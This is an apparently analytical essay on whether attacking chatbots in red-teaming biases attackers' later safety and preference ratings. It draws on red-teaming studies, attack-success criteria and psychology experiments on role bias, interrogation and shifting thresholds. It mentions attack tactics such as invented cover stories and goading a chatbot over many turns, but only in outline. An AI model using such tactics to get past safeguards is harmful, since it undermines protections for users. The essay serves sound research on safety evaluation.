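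In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), workers tried to goad a chatbot into offensive replies over 14-turn conversations. They labelled every reply as they went, including the safe ones, and three other people then verified the labels. This check could have caught safe replies labelled as offensive. It could also have caught offensive replies labelled as safe, which the other projects had no way to detect.

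The workers guessed how much of the population would consider a reply unsafe (almost nobody, less than 10%, less than half or more than half), rather than simply saying whether it offended them. This may reduce the influence of an attacker's own threshold, since someone who has stopped being shocked may still know what shocks other people.

The agreement figures that Xu and colleagues give for these conversations, however, come from a separate task in which a different group of workers sorted the messages by type of offensive language, so they do not compare attackers with anyone else. When the only question was whether a message was offensive, these workers' agreement was 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. That is close to the 0.55 for Anthropic's reviewers, although the two measures aren't identical. This supports the idea that people disagree about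 harm to roughly this extent whether or not they have attacked a model.

### Did attackers and reviewers answer the same question?

Two people can disagree about whether an attack succeeded because one of them made a mistake or because they define success differently. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) separate the criteria for a successful attack from the person or program that applies them. They argue that comparing two success rates tells us little if the criteria differ.

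Anthropic asked its attackers and reviewers nearly the same question, but it deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so each person could apply a different standard. Leaving harm undefined is common in red-teaming research. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five had developed their own.

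Wan and colleagues distinguish between judging whether a model did what the request asked and judging whether its output could cause harm. When they asked a model for fake news, it produced an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two automated judges flagged the story for violence, and two others treated it as a parody.

Anthropic's attackers may have leaned towards judging an attack by whether it achieved what they intended, because they had written down a plan before each attack and knew whether it had worked. Suppose Marta wants a recipe for a poison, and after several refusals the chatbot gives her a recipe for something harmless. She rates the attack 4 because the chatbot finally did what she wanted, but a reviewer who knows some chemistry rates it 1. The next day the chatbot refuses to give her a recipe but calls her an idiot. She rates that attack 0 because her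 plan failed, while the reviewer rates it 3 because the chatbot said something bad.

Marta overstates the success of her attacks on the first day and understates it on the second, though her threshold for what counts as harmful is the same on both days. She may also misjudge an attack because she doesn't know enough chemistry. Ganguli and colleagues say they were unsure whether their crowdworkers had the expertise to evaluate answers about bombs or methamphetamine.

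Wan and colleagues ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 responses to see how much the choice of judge matters. All eight agreed on 928 of them, nearly all of which they considered failures, such as obvious refusals. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the paper's first author had labelled as successes.

The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model under attack. Two judges' scores differed on which of the two models was easier to attack. The judges were programs that had not attacked a model and did not stand to gain from a high score, so different criteria and ordinary errors can together produce a fourfold gap without any bias from attacking.

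Results also depend on where a study draws the line between failure and success. In Wan and colleagues' study, one judge scored responses from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more as successes, but 1.3% when they counted only the top score. Ganguli and colleagues drew the line between 2 and 3. If an attacker gives an attack a 2 and a reviewer gives it a 3, they disagree completely in a yes-or-no comparison, even though their scores differ by only one point.

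### From one's own attacks to other people's conversations

Attackers' ratings of their own success are therefore a poor substitute for someone else's ratings, even when the attackers are trying to be honest. This matters when developers train on self-ratings, as DeepMind did with Sparrow. Checking only the claimed successes would not be enough to correct the ratings, because it would miss the successes that attackers failed to notice.

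But even if people are biased when they rate their own attacks, that would not show that attacking changes how they rate anything else. Marta has a stake in her own attack, but she may still be fair when she rates answers to a stranger's question about a broken boiler, because she has no stake in it.

Even if attackers rate their own attacks accurately, attacking could still affect their later work. Marta might agree with every reviewer about her attacks, where the requests really are suspect, and then carry her suspicion over to harmless requests. Some reviewers may have been affected too. They came from the same site as a few of the attackers, and any who had attacked the model before might share any habits Marta has picked up.

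The two tasks also require different judgments. In a self-rating, a person judges how well their attack went, while in a preference rating they judge which of two responses is better. If Marta overestimated the harm in every response by the same amount, her self-ratings would be too high, but she would still consider the same response less harmful. Her preferences would shift if attacking made some kinds of response look worse than others, such as detailed answers compared with refusals. A self-rating can't show this because it is a single number for a whole conversation.

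## Does being assigned an adversarial side change what people believe?

When researchers randomly assign someone a side to argue, that person tends to become more convinced that the side is right. The change can appear within an hour and persist after the argument ends, and paying people to be accurate has not removed it. But in the main experiments, people judged only the dispute or client they had just worked on, whereas Marta has to judge an unrelated case when she switches from attacking to rating.

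Random assignment stops people from choosing their own role, which could otherwise bias any comparison of attackers with reviewers. Practising lawyers, for example, tend to overrate their own side's chances, but they also choose which side to work for.

### Law students predict a winner

*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) describes a study in which 391 students at two American law schools held mock Supreme Court arguments about a real insider-trading case. In each group of three, one student argued for the government, one argued for the defendant and one played the judge. Most of them learned their role in class, read about the case for 15 to 30 minutes and argued it for ten. They then predicted the winner in an anonymous survey.

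Half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant and 40% of the judges. The gap between the two groups of advocates was 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of 11.

The Supreme Court never heard the case, so nobody knows which prediction was right. But the students were assigned sides at random, so the two groups should have made about the same predictions. The gap between them means that at least one group was biased, though the bias may have affected only a minority of students. For example, if 20% would have backed the government in either role and 50% would have backed the defendant, the assignment would have changed the answers of only the remaining 30%.

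More time in the role did not seem to matter much. In one semester, students learned their side five days ahead, and the gap was 29 points. With only 51 advocates, though, the margin of error was 26 points. Spamann also cites a study in which moot-court students showed a similar bias after typically spending more than 30 hours on their case.

### Paying people to be accurate

Spamann's students faced no penalty for answering as loyal advocates, but Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, gave people a reason to be accurate. In their study, 149 students in Bonn imagined being interns for the prosecution or the defence in the trial of an office worker accused of stealing €5,200 from his employer's safe. Everyone read the same evidence and spent 20 minutes outlining an argument for their side. Their work for that side was then over, and they could earn €5 by correctly predicting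 how real judges had decided the case.

Sixty-four percent of the prosecution's interns predicted a conviction, compared with 50% of the defence's. In a second experiment, with 92 people and the prize raised to €100, the gap was 16 points (56% against 40%). Neither result is strong alone, because the first narrowly passed a significance test for bias in the expected direction only, and the second narrowly missed. Pooling them gives a gap of about 15 points, with a margin of error of about 12.

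Engel and Glöckner also paid the €100 prize in only one case out of ten, so a correct prediction was worth about €10 on average, only twice as much as before. But people took about 40 seconds to decide instead of 24, so they probably tried harder.

In a third experiment, 29 interns stayed in their roles and negotiated a plea bargain, after instructions explaining that an accurate prediction would help their own side. The two sides' predictions of a conviction differed by only 9 points, but their offers were much further apart. The prosecution demanded a fine of at least 70 days' income on average, and the defence would accept at most 18. A preference rating is also a choice, so it would matter if roles affected choices more than beliefs. But the sample was tiny, and half of the defence interns refused to settle.

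Experienced debaters also come to believe their own arguments. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international competitions that randomly assign each debater a side of a motion. The debaters' factual beliefs shifted in favour of their assigned side, and they became more confident in its position. An earlier version of the paper also reports a shift in attitudes.

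These effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of argument between the two sides and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. Competitive debaters often have to defend views they don't hold, but this practice evidently did not prevent the effects.

### Experts who thought one side had hired them

A preference rater applies guidelines to material that someone else has supplied and does not argue for a side. A forensic expert does the same when scoring how dangerous an offender is. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders with two well-researched risk-assessment instruments. All received the same files, but some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

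The deception was necessary because lawyers look for experts who are likely to support their case, as the Association for Psychological Science explains in *Predicting Sexual Crime*. In a real trial, an expert who agrees with the prosecution may have already held that view before the prosecution contacted them.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defense. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would then give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. Murrie and colleagues call this an "allegiance effect" and attribute it to only some of the experts.

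The experts showed the bias despite their professional training and a formal scoring system, and without having to argue a case. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, they still did not recognise the bias in themselves when the researchers later sent them their scores for comparison.

### How a side could change a judgment

One possible mechanism is selective search, where people look mainly for evidence that helps their side. Engel and Glöckner tested this by recording which pages of evidence each intern opened while writing. Interns who viewed the incriminating pages more often were more likely to predict a conviction, but the two sides viewed them about equally often, with the prosecution's interns viewing them 2.13 times each on average and the defence's 2.12 times.

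Participants in this test had little opportunity to search selectively, because everyone had to read all the evidence once. An attacker like Marta has much more freedom, because she decides what to ask the model and so largely determines what evidence she sees.

Another mechanism is motivated weighing, where people see all the evidence but give more weight to the parts that support what they want to be true. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) attribute the bias to this mechanism in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, a review of their own negotiation experiments. Engel and Glöckner describe a study by Simon, Stenstrom and Read in which participants investigated a cheating case on behalf of either the university or the student. Although told to be fair and objective, participants came to want their own side to win, and the two groups' verdicts differed by 17 points. In a later study by the same researchers,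 people who more strongly wanted their side to win were also more biased.

Wanting to win can't fully explain the Bonn results, because those interns had finished working for their side and could gain only by being accurate. Engel and Glöckner prefer a third explanation, coherence, in which a person's separate judgments gradually change until they all fit one story.

Suppose an intern for the prosecution starts out believing that Hans is guilty. A technician saw Hans hurry out of the office, which fits that belief. But a manager saw him across town 46 minutes after someone opened the safe, and the drive takes 45 to 50 minutes. Hans had also changed his clothes. The intern decides that the manager probably misjudged the time. With a weaker alibi, Hans looks guiltier, so the technician seems more reliable, which makes the alibi look weaker still. The intern may stop caring who wins after the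 argument ends, but by then they see every piece of evidence differently.

To measure this drift, Engel and Glöckner had participants rate similar evidence before they had heard of Hans, in harmless stories such as one about a person who brought flowers for a colleague. Participants rated the evidence again at the end, on a 1,000-point scale. The prosecution's interns lowered their ratings of the evidence for innocence by 125 points and barely changed their ratings of the evidence for guilt. The defence's interns lowered their ratings of the evidence for guilt by 55 points and of the evidence for innocence by 16. Participants mostly discounted the evidence against their side, without exaggerating the evidence for it.

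In the statistical analysis, these changes accounted for the whole effect of the assigned side on predictions. However, participants gave their final ratings after predicting the verdict, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match their prediction.

Motivation and coherence may also work together. *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (Simon and Read, 2023) uses coherence to explain motivated reasoning, along with confirmation bias, hindsight bias and several others. A theory that explains so many biases is hard to test against rival theories, because most of the evidence for them fits it too.

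A simpler explanation is that people easily remember arguments they have made. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* discusses an auditor who persuades a client to keep using her firm by arguing that it can help the client succeed. When she later reports on whether the client's business will survive, the reasons she gave for expecting success come to mind easily. Like Marta, the auditor has two jobs, but both of hers concern the same client.

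### When people learn their side

If being assigned a side changes how people read evidence, they should be less biased when they read it before learning their side. Early bargaining research could not test this. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that negotiators with more biased ideas of a fair outcome had longer strikes in a bargaining game, but stubborn people might be both more biased and slower to settle.

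Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer addressed this problem in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) by varying when people learned their role. Autor's lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe the design. Pairs of participants read 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a driver. They said what settlement would be fair and predicted what the judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000. They then had 30 minutes to negotiate, and both sides paid legal fees for every five minutes without a deal.

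Some participants knew from the start whether they were the motorcyclist or the driver. Others found out only after they had read the testimony and made their predictions. Pairs who knew their roles from the start reached agreement less often.

The participants who learned their roles late had no side when they made their predictions, so those predictions could not favour one. It is more telling that they still settled more often once they had a side and money at stake. Their neutral first reading seems to have lasted, at least for half an hour. This may be because, as Autor's slides suggest, people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate they have already made.

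This finding has since become less certain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who learned their role early again settled less often, but the effect was substantially smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still count the replication as a success, which seems generous, because a result in the same direction is weak support when the Bayesian analysis favours no effect.

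They also report that how participants weighed the legal arguments fully explained why people who knew their roles early settled less often. This is the most direct evidence for motivated weighing in the bargaining experiments, although the difference in settlement rates may be very small.

The result would be of limited use to Marta even if it were solid. If she read a conversation before attacking anything, her first impression of it might last through the attacks. But she usually reads the afternoon's conversations for the first time that afternoon, so she has no earlier impression of them.

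### What reduced the bias

The most effective remedy in these experiments was to have people list the weaknesses in their own case. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students in 49 pairs. Some pairs also received a note saying that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their case, with space to list their own.

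Without the list, motorcyclists predicted an award $21,783 higher than drivers did, on average. With it, the difference was $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. The share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

The warning in the note probably did not cause the improvement. In an earlier experiment, Babcock and colleagues told people about the bias without asking them to list anything, and neither the bias nor the settlement rate changed. People expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

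Spamann's reminder to be neutral also did little. In two semesters, half of the students read, before making their predictions, that they should now answer as a "neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 points among advocates who saw the reminder and 31 among those who learned their roles in class and did not see it. The 26-point gap had a margin of error of 26 points, so the experiment may have missed a moderate effect.

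Unexpectedly, 42% of the students who saw the reminder in those two semesters predicted a government win, compared with 24% of those who did not. An instruction to be neutral can change people's answers overall without bringing the two sides much closer together. A developer who gave attackers such an instruction before they rated responses might see the ratings change and wrongly conclude that it had removed a bias.

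Spamann mentions one other remedy that worked, from an experiment by Schweizer. Participants estimated the probability of each part of a case separately, and Schweizer then showed them what their estimates implied when combined. Judging each part separately should interrupt the drift towards one story.

Slower decisions may also reduce the bias. In Engel and Glöckner's first two experiments, the half of participants who predicted the verdict faster showed a clear bias, and the slower half did not. Thinking for longer may have corrected the bias, or less biased people may have found the decision harder and taken longer. Engel and Glöckner also cite evidence that coherence effects fade with time. If an attacker's judgment becomes biased in the same way, a long enough break before rating might undo the bias, but these experiments do not show how long the break would have to be.

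### From one's own case to a stranger's conversation

The table shows what participants judged in each experiment and whether they were still working for a side when they did so.

| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Still on a side? | Gap between sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spamann | 391 law students | The winner of the case they had argued | No | 30 points |
| Engel and Glöckner, first experiment | 149 students | The verdict in the case they had argued | No | 14 points |
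| Engel and Glöckner, second experiment | 92 people | The verdict in the case they had argued | No | 16 points |
| Babcock and colleagues, without the list | 52 business students | The award in their own dispute | Yes | $21,783 |
| Murrie and colleagues | 108 forensic experts | The risk posed by offenders in their supposed client's case | Yes | Up to 0.85 standard deviations |
| Schwardmann and colleagues | Competitive debaters | Facts related to their own motion | Before and after the debate | Smaller than in laboratory studies |

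These results apply most directly to attackers who judge their own conversations, as Anthropic's did. An attacker who thinks of herself as prosecuting the model will probably discount signs that a response was harmless, and so overstate how well her attack worked.

An attacker may not resemble a prosecutor, however. Lawyers and debaters argue that something is true, whereas Marta tries to make something happen. The excuses she invents, such as the novelist's, are arguments for granting the request. If people come to believe what they argue, a morning of making these arguments could make her more sympathetic to such requests, and therefore more lenient. But she knows she invented the novelist, whereas a debater's motion might be true, so she may persuade herself less. The experiments on assigned sides therefore suggest that attacking could affect judgment, but they don't show whether it would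 make her more suspicious or more lenient.

The gaps in the table are also larger than a developer should expect, because nearly all of them compare two opposing sides, while a developer would compare attackers with people who have no side. In Spamann's experiment, the student judges, who were neutral, differed from the government's advocates by 10 points and from the defendant's by 20. Even if the whole effect carried over to later work, the difference between attackers and other raters might be closer to those figures than to the 30 points between the two groups of advocates.

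Any such effect might not carry over to new material. Murrie's experts come closest to judging new material, because they scored four different case files, according to Big Think, but they believed throughout that they were working for the same client. Marta would be in a similar position if she rated strangers' conversations while still thinking of herself as a member of the attack team, which could happen if a developer gave her both tasks in one session under one job title.

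Some researchers describe the effect as a state of mind, not just an opinion about one case. Simon, Ahn and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Adversarial Mindset* that competition itself triggers a distinct mindset. Simon says in *The Adversarial Bias* that an adversarial role also changes people's motivations. A mindset could in principle last into the next task. But according to Temple Law School's summary of the 2020 paper, one of its main parts is "myside bias", the tendency to see one's own case too favourably, and Marta has no case of her own in the afternoon.

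A bias is more likely to spread through general beliefs. About half of the statements that Engel and Glöckner's interns rated were not about Hans. One was that people can generally trust an eyewitness who has seen the suspect once or twice before. An intern who came to believe this while arguing against Hans could apply it to the next defendant. Marta's doubts about anyone who says a question is for a novel could spread the same way.

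Engel and Glöckner averaged the general statements with those about the specific case, so their figures do not show whether the general beliefs changed. They could find out by analysing the two kinds separately.

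## Does questioning someone to catch them out make the questioner more suspicious?

People who ask someone probing questions usually come to trust that person more. Police investigators tend to be more suspicious than other people, but the experiments suggest this comes from their expectations and training rather than from the questioning. Marta also asks questions to catch something out, so she might come to trust a model that withstands her attacks and distrust one that gives in. This is only a prediction, because the experiments involved people judging other people's honesty.

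### Interrogators who expected a guilty suspect

In *On the Psychology of Confessions*, Kassin (2005) recalls asking many police investigators whether their methods might make innocent people confess. The most common answer was that they do not interrogate innocent people. Before an interrogation starts, they have usually interviewed the suspect and decided he is lying.

Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky tested the effect of such a belief in 2003. Some participants stole $100 in a staged theft, and others did something similar but innocent. Other participants then interrogated them over headphones from another room. The researchers had led some interrogators to believe that most suspects were guilty and others to believe that most were innocent.

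Interrogators who expected guilt asked more questions that presumed it and pressed harder for a confession. Afterwards, they were also 23% more likely to judge the suspect guilty. The researchers then played recordings to people who did not know what each interrogator had expected. When the interrogator had expected guilt, these listeners thought the suspect sounded more defensive and was somewhat more likely to have committed the theft.

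The listeners found the innocent suspects' denials more plausible than the guilty ones'. But interrogators who expected guilt pressed innocent suspects hardest. Kassin thinks they took a plausible denial as a sign that a guilty person was resisting.

In what psychologists call behavioural confirmation, a belief about someone changes how you treat them, and their reaction then seems to confirm the belief. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) cites later studies of laypeople and police officers that support this account.

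An attacker's expectations could similarly affect how a chatbot behaves. Anthropic's early chatbot could get stuck giving evasive responses after one objectionable request, so an attacker who expected bad behaviour and pressed hard might well have seen more of it. A reviewer would then read the same evasive conversation, just as the listeners heard the defensiveness that the interrogators had provoked. So even when a reviewer agrees with an attacker, the attacker's expectations may still have had an influence.

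The 2003 experiment cannot show how questioning affects suspicion, however, because every interrogator asked questions. Questioning may have made all of them more trusting. For example, if the interrogators who expected guilt went from 80% to 60% sure of it, and the others went from 20% to 10%, both groups would have become more trusting, but the first would still give more guilty verdicts.

### Training and experience

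In *He's Guilty!*, Meissner and Kassin (2002) showed people videos of eight men denying a crime, four of whom were guilty. The viewers were 44 police investigators from Florida and Ontario, 20 students with some training in interrogation and 20 without any. Viewers with more training and experience were more likely to call the men liars, but they were no better at telling who was lying. The investigators were also more confident than the students.

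This "investigator bias" is a lower threshold for calling someone a liar, much like suspicion in a preference rater. Accuracy alone would not reveal it. A trusting viewer who calls two of the eight men liars and is right about one has judged four men correctly, one liar and three truth-tellers. A suspicious viewer who calls six of them liars and is right about three has also judged four correctly, three liars and one truth-teller.

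The investigators may have been suspicious before they joined the police. Suspicious officers may also stay in the job longer or seek out more training, which would make experience look like the cause. An earlier experiment by Kassin and Fong, which Kassin summarises, avoided this problem by randomly choosing which students to train in the Reid technique, an influential American interrogation method. All the students then watched videos of suspects. The trained students leaned towards guilty verdicts. They were less accurate than the untrained students but more confident, and they gave more reasons for their verdicts.

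The Reid technique teaches investigators to treat signs such as averted eyes and slouching as evidence of lying, although research has not found them reliable. Honest people show these signs too, so someone trained to look for them can find a reason to doubt almost anyone.

Attackers may learn something similar. A worker who has read Anthropic's tip about inventing advice from the day before might distrust an ordinary user who mentions yesterday's conversation, even if she has never attacked a model. Her distrust would then come from the training rather than from attacking.

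None of the viewers in these two experiments questioned the men they judged, so investigator bias is weak evidence about the effect of questioning. It is evidence about the effect of training, and perhaps about the kind of person who joins the police.

### Why a probing question makes people more trusting

A probing question can openly challenge someone or just ask them to say more. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, describes the probing effect as a tendency to believe people more when they have been questioned than when they give the same answer without being questioned. Just hearing the questions is enough to produce the effect, but it does not make anyone better at telling truth from lies.

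*Behavioral Adaptation, Confidence, and Heuristic-Based Explanations of the Probing Effect* (Levine and McCornack, 2001) reviews the earlier experiments. In one from 1989, people who asked probing questions were more likely than people who did not to rate the speaker as honest, with a correlation of 0.22. In another, from 1991, the correlation was 0.57. If the groups were equal in size, these correlations correspond to gaps of about 0.45 and 1.4 standard deviations, which are moderate and very large effects.

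Many researchers thought the speakers were responsible. In their view, a speaker who faces a probing question realises that the questioner may be suspicious and tries harder to look honest, which convinces the questioner.

The speakers' behaviour does not fit this explanation well. Of nine changes in behaviour that earlier studies had linked to probing, six should have made speakers look less honest. For example, probed speakers made more speech errors, which people commonly take as a sign of lying.

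One earlier result does suggest that speakers adapt a little to sceptical questioning. Stiff and Miller (1986), in *Come to think of it*, filmed 45 people answering either friendly or sceptical questions, then dubbed neutral questions over the originals. The 139 observers could not tell which kind of question a speaker had faced, but they rated those who had faced scepticism as slightly more truthful (a correlation of 0.14). The speakers must have differed in some way, although none of the ten behaviours the researchers measured changed reliably with the type of question.

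Levine and McCornack tested the explanation by keeping the speakers' behaviour constant. They filmed students explaining their answers to a questionnaire about their attitudes. The researchers had replaced some of those answers with different opinions, which the students had to defend. After each response, an experimenter asked the student to say a little more.

The researchers then made four versions of the same eight clips. The first kept the original question, the second replaced it with a friendlier one, and the third replaced it with a disbelieving one that began "I don't think you really circled that." In the fourth, they cut the question, so the answer ran straight into the explanation.

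Each of 337 people watched one version. Those who heard a probing question rated the speakers as more honest than those who heard none, even though the speakers said and did the same things in every version. So the effect must have come at least partly from what viewers inferred from the question.

One possible reason is that people feel more confident in their judgment after hearing someone answer a question, and confident people tend to be more trusting. The results did not support this explanation either.

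The remaining explanation is that people use a mental shortcut and assume that probing exposes liars. A speaker who answers without an obvious slip therefore seems honest. Levine and McCornack tested this explanation in two further studies. The first, with 136 people, gave ambiguous results, and the second, with 143, supported it. The shortcut is the best of the three explanations, but there is less evidence for it than for the probing effect.

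The shortcut should work for someone who only reads an attack as well as for the attacker, since the 337 viewers had not asked the questions themselves. But asking the questions may have its own effect. In *Interpersonal Deception* (Buller, Strzyzewski and Hunsaker, 1991), 50 observers watched recorded interviews. The interviewers believed the speakers more than the observers did and were worse at detecting lies.

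Buller and colleagues had predicted this partly because keeping a conversation going takes effort. It takes Marta less effort because she types her questions and can reread the responses.

Police officers may not show the same difference. Hartwig (2005), in *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, had 30 experienced officers each interrogate one suspect however they liked and watch a recording of another interrogation. They were right 56.7% of the time in both tasks, which is close to chance. This suggests that asking the questions did not help them, but as with the eight men in the videos, they could have been more suspicious in one task than the other and still been equally accurate.

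### Expectation and success

Much of the apparent conflict between the two bodies of research disappears when one looks at what differed between the groups in each experiment.

| Experiment | What differed | Did the judges ask the questions? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky | What they expected | Yes | More guilty verdicts from those who expected guilt |
| Kassin and Fong | Whether they had training | No | More guilty verdicts after training |
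| Meissner and Kassin | Job, training and experience | No | More verdicts of lying from trained and experienced viewers |
| Buller and colleagues, 1989 | Whether they asked probing questions | Yes | More trust after asking |
| Levine and McCornack, first study | Whether they heard a probing question | No | More trust after hearing one |

The experiments that found more suspicion varied expectation, training or occupation, while those that found more trust varied the questioning. These results can all be true, because an interrogator may start out suspicious, become a little less so by asking questions, and still finish more suspicious than someone who expected innocence.

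A stronger possibility is that questioning has opposite effects on trusting and suspicious people. If you already think someone is lying, a smooth answer may seem like further proof. The way Kassin's interrogators reacted to innocent suspects suggests this, but Levine and McCornack report that the probing effect has appeared whether or not the questioner was suspicious.

Bond, Malloy and colleagues (2004) tested whether asking questions would instead make prison inmates less trusting, because they expected inmates to assume that people lie. Each judge heard a speaker describe a video, truthfully or not, and secretly gave a thumbs up or down to show whether they believed the speaker. The judge then asked questions and judged again. Inmates who relied on mental shortcuts became more trusting after asking questions.

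This before-and-after comparison is close to the one needed for Marta's case, but the inmates judged the same speaker twice, whereas Marta goes on to judge strangers' conversations.

Milder suspicion doesn't seem to remove trust either. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, notes that warning people about possible lies reduced their tendency to believe a speaker but did not eliminate it. Telling an attacker that a model may be unsafe might therefore weaken the probing effect without reversing it.

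Whether the questioner catches the speaker out may matter more than what the questioner expected. In the probing experiments, the speaker usually answered a mild question about a personal opinion, and the questioner couldn't check the answer, so hardly anyone got caught. If people trust a speaker because he seems to have passed a test, they would presumably stop trusting him if he obviously failed it.

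Judgments evidently depend on what a question draws out, and not only on the fact that someone asked it. Hartwig and her colleagues taught some of 82 police trainees to hold back their evidence until a suspect had given his account. Guilty suspects then contradicted the evidence more often, and the trained interrogators judged 85.4% of suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for the untrained. In an experiment by Levine (2023), 81 South Korean students judged interviews with Americans, and their accuracy ranged from about 30% to 65% depending on the type of question.

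### Predictions for a model that resists and one that yields

A red-teamer usually knows at once whether an attack has worked. If Marta's model refuses everything she tries, the probing effect should lead her to trust it. That afternoon, she would judge an answer about mixing cleaning products more leniently, assuming that such a careful model wouldn't give dangerous advice.

If the model gives in repeatedly, the prediction reverses. The questioner has seen it fail the test, so she becomes suspicious and looks for faults in the same answer. The simulated car crash experiment weakly supports this prediction.

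Both predictions go beyond the evidence because they assume that trust in a speaker carries over to later responses that the attacker did not prompt. This is most plausible when the afternoon's responses come from the same model, since Marta has less reason to transfer her trust or distrust to a different one.

Marta's expectations could also weaken the first prediction. If her supervisor tells her that the model is dangerous, she may see each refusal as resistance she has yet to break, as Kassin's interrogators apparently saw denials. A morning of failed attacks would then leave her as suspicious as before.

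If successful attacks make raters trust the model less and failed attacks make them trust it more, attacking may have no single effect on raters. The two effects might roughly cancel out in someone who has seen the model both resist and yield. As models become harder to attack, ratings should become more lenient, even if the attackers and their instructions stay the same. Attackers would also read fewer harmful responses, which could change their judgments for separate reasons.

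### Judging honesty and judging text

These experiments are an imperfect guide to preference rating, because someone rating a chatbot's response can see what they are judging, while someone judging a lie has to infer it. People judging lies are right only about 54% of the time on average, according to Kassin and colleagues, and with so little evidence they may rely heavily on an expectation or a shortcut. Marta can read the whole response, and if it contains a recipe for poison, she doesn't need to guess whether the model is trustworthy.

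A rater still cannot see everything she needs to judge. She may not know whether medical advice is correct, or whether a user who asks how to open a shed's padlock really owns the shed. Trust is likely to matter most in such cases. Suspicion could also change her choice between a detailed answer and a flat refusal from the same model. It would count mainly against the detailed answer, because the refusal contains little to distrust.

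Marta's role also differs from an interrogator's because she tells the lies. Inventing cover stories may teach her to recognise other people's lies instead of making her doubt everyone. Hartwig cites studies in which criminals had more accurate beliefs about lying than other people, and an experiment in which they detected lies better than chance. But criminals differ from other people in many ways, and they have usually had more practice at lying than Marta would get in one morning.

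## Does seeing many harmful responses change where people draw the line?

People move the line between acceptable and unacceptable when the mix of cases they see changes. In laboratory experiments, students rejected more borderline research proposals once clearly unethical ones became rare, and other students called fewer dots blue once blue dots became common. If Marta's attacks often succeed, she will see many harmful responses and will probably judge them more leniently by the end of the morning. Her judgments of ordinary responses in the afternoon are harder to predict, because two explanations of the experiments imply opposite errors.

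### A model of the harm threshold

Suppose every response has a degree of apparent harm, meaning how harmful it looks to Marta. Apparent harm follows a bell curve for each kind of response, with an average of 0 for harmless responses, 1.5 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The curves overlap, so a careful answer about cleaning products can look more harmful than some smoothly worded bad advice. Marta flags a response as harmful whenever its apparent harm exceeds her threshold.

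| Marta's threshold | Harmless responses she flags | Harmful responses she misses | Pairs of harmless responses in which she flags only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 (suspicious) | 36% | 13% | 46% |
| 0.75 (halfway) | 23% | 23% | 35% |
| 1.15 (lenient) | 13% | 36% | 22% |

When Marta moves her threshold, she makes fewer mistakes of one kind but more of the other. Her ability to tell the two kinds of response apart depends on the distance between the curves, which stays the same.

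When harmful responses are rare, flagging more readily mostly adds false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 afternoon responses are harmful. If Marta lowers her threshold from 0.75 to 0.35, she catches two more harmful responses but also flags about 134 more harmless ones. If she instead raises it to 1.15, she flags about 100 fewer harmless responses and misses about three more harmful ones. The higher threshold produces fewer mistakes in this example, though one missed harmful response may matter more than many false alarms.

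The last column of the table connects the threshold to preference ratings. If Marta flags only one response in a pair, she will probably choose the other, however useful the flagged one is. If she flags both or neither, she can choose the more useful one. The percentages are calculated as if the two responses in a pair were unrelated. In real pairs, both responses answer the same prompt and tend to be similar, so she would flag only one of them less often than the table shows.

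If Marta's threshold stayed at 0.75 but every response seemed 0.4 points less harmful after a morning of reading vile text, she would give the same labels as if her threshold had risen to 1.15.

### When clear cases become rare

For *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) ran seven experiments with Harvard students. In the one closest to Marta's work, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments, which other people had already rated for acceptability. In one harmless proposal, researchers would ask participants to list cities they would like to visit. In an unethical one, they would ask participants to lick frozen human faeces. In an ambiguous one, they would hand out a plant as an itching remedy when it actually caused itching.

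Half of the students saw a constant share of unethical proposals, one third. For the other half, the share fell in steps from a third to about 4%, and these students began to reject ambiguous proposals of a kind they had approved earlier. The first group's standards stayed the same.

In simpler tasks, people also widened a category as examples of it became rare. When blue dots fell from 50% to 6% of a long series, students began calling purplish dots blue. In a study of 48 students, some saw threatening faces become equally rare, and they began to judge milder faces as threatening.

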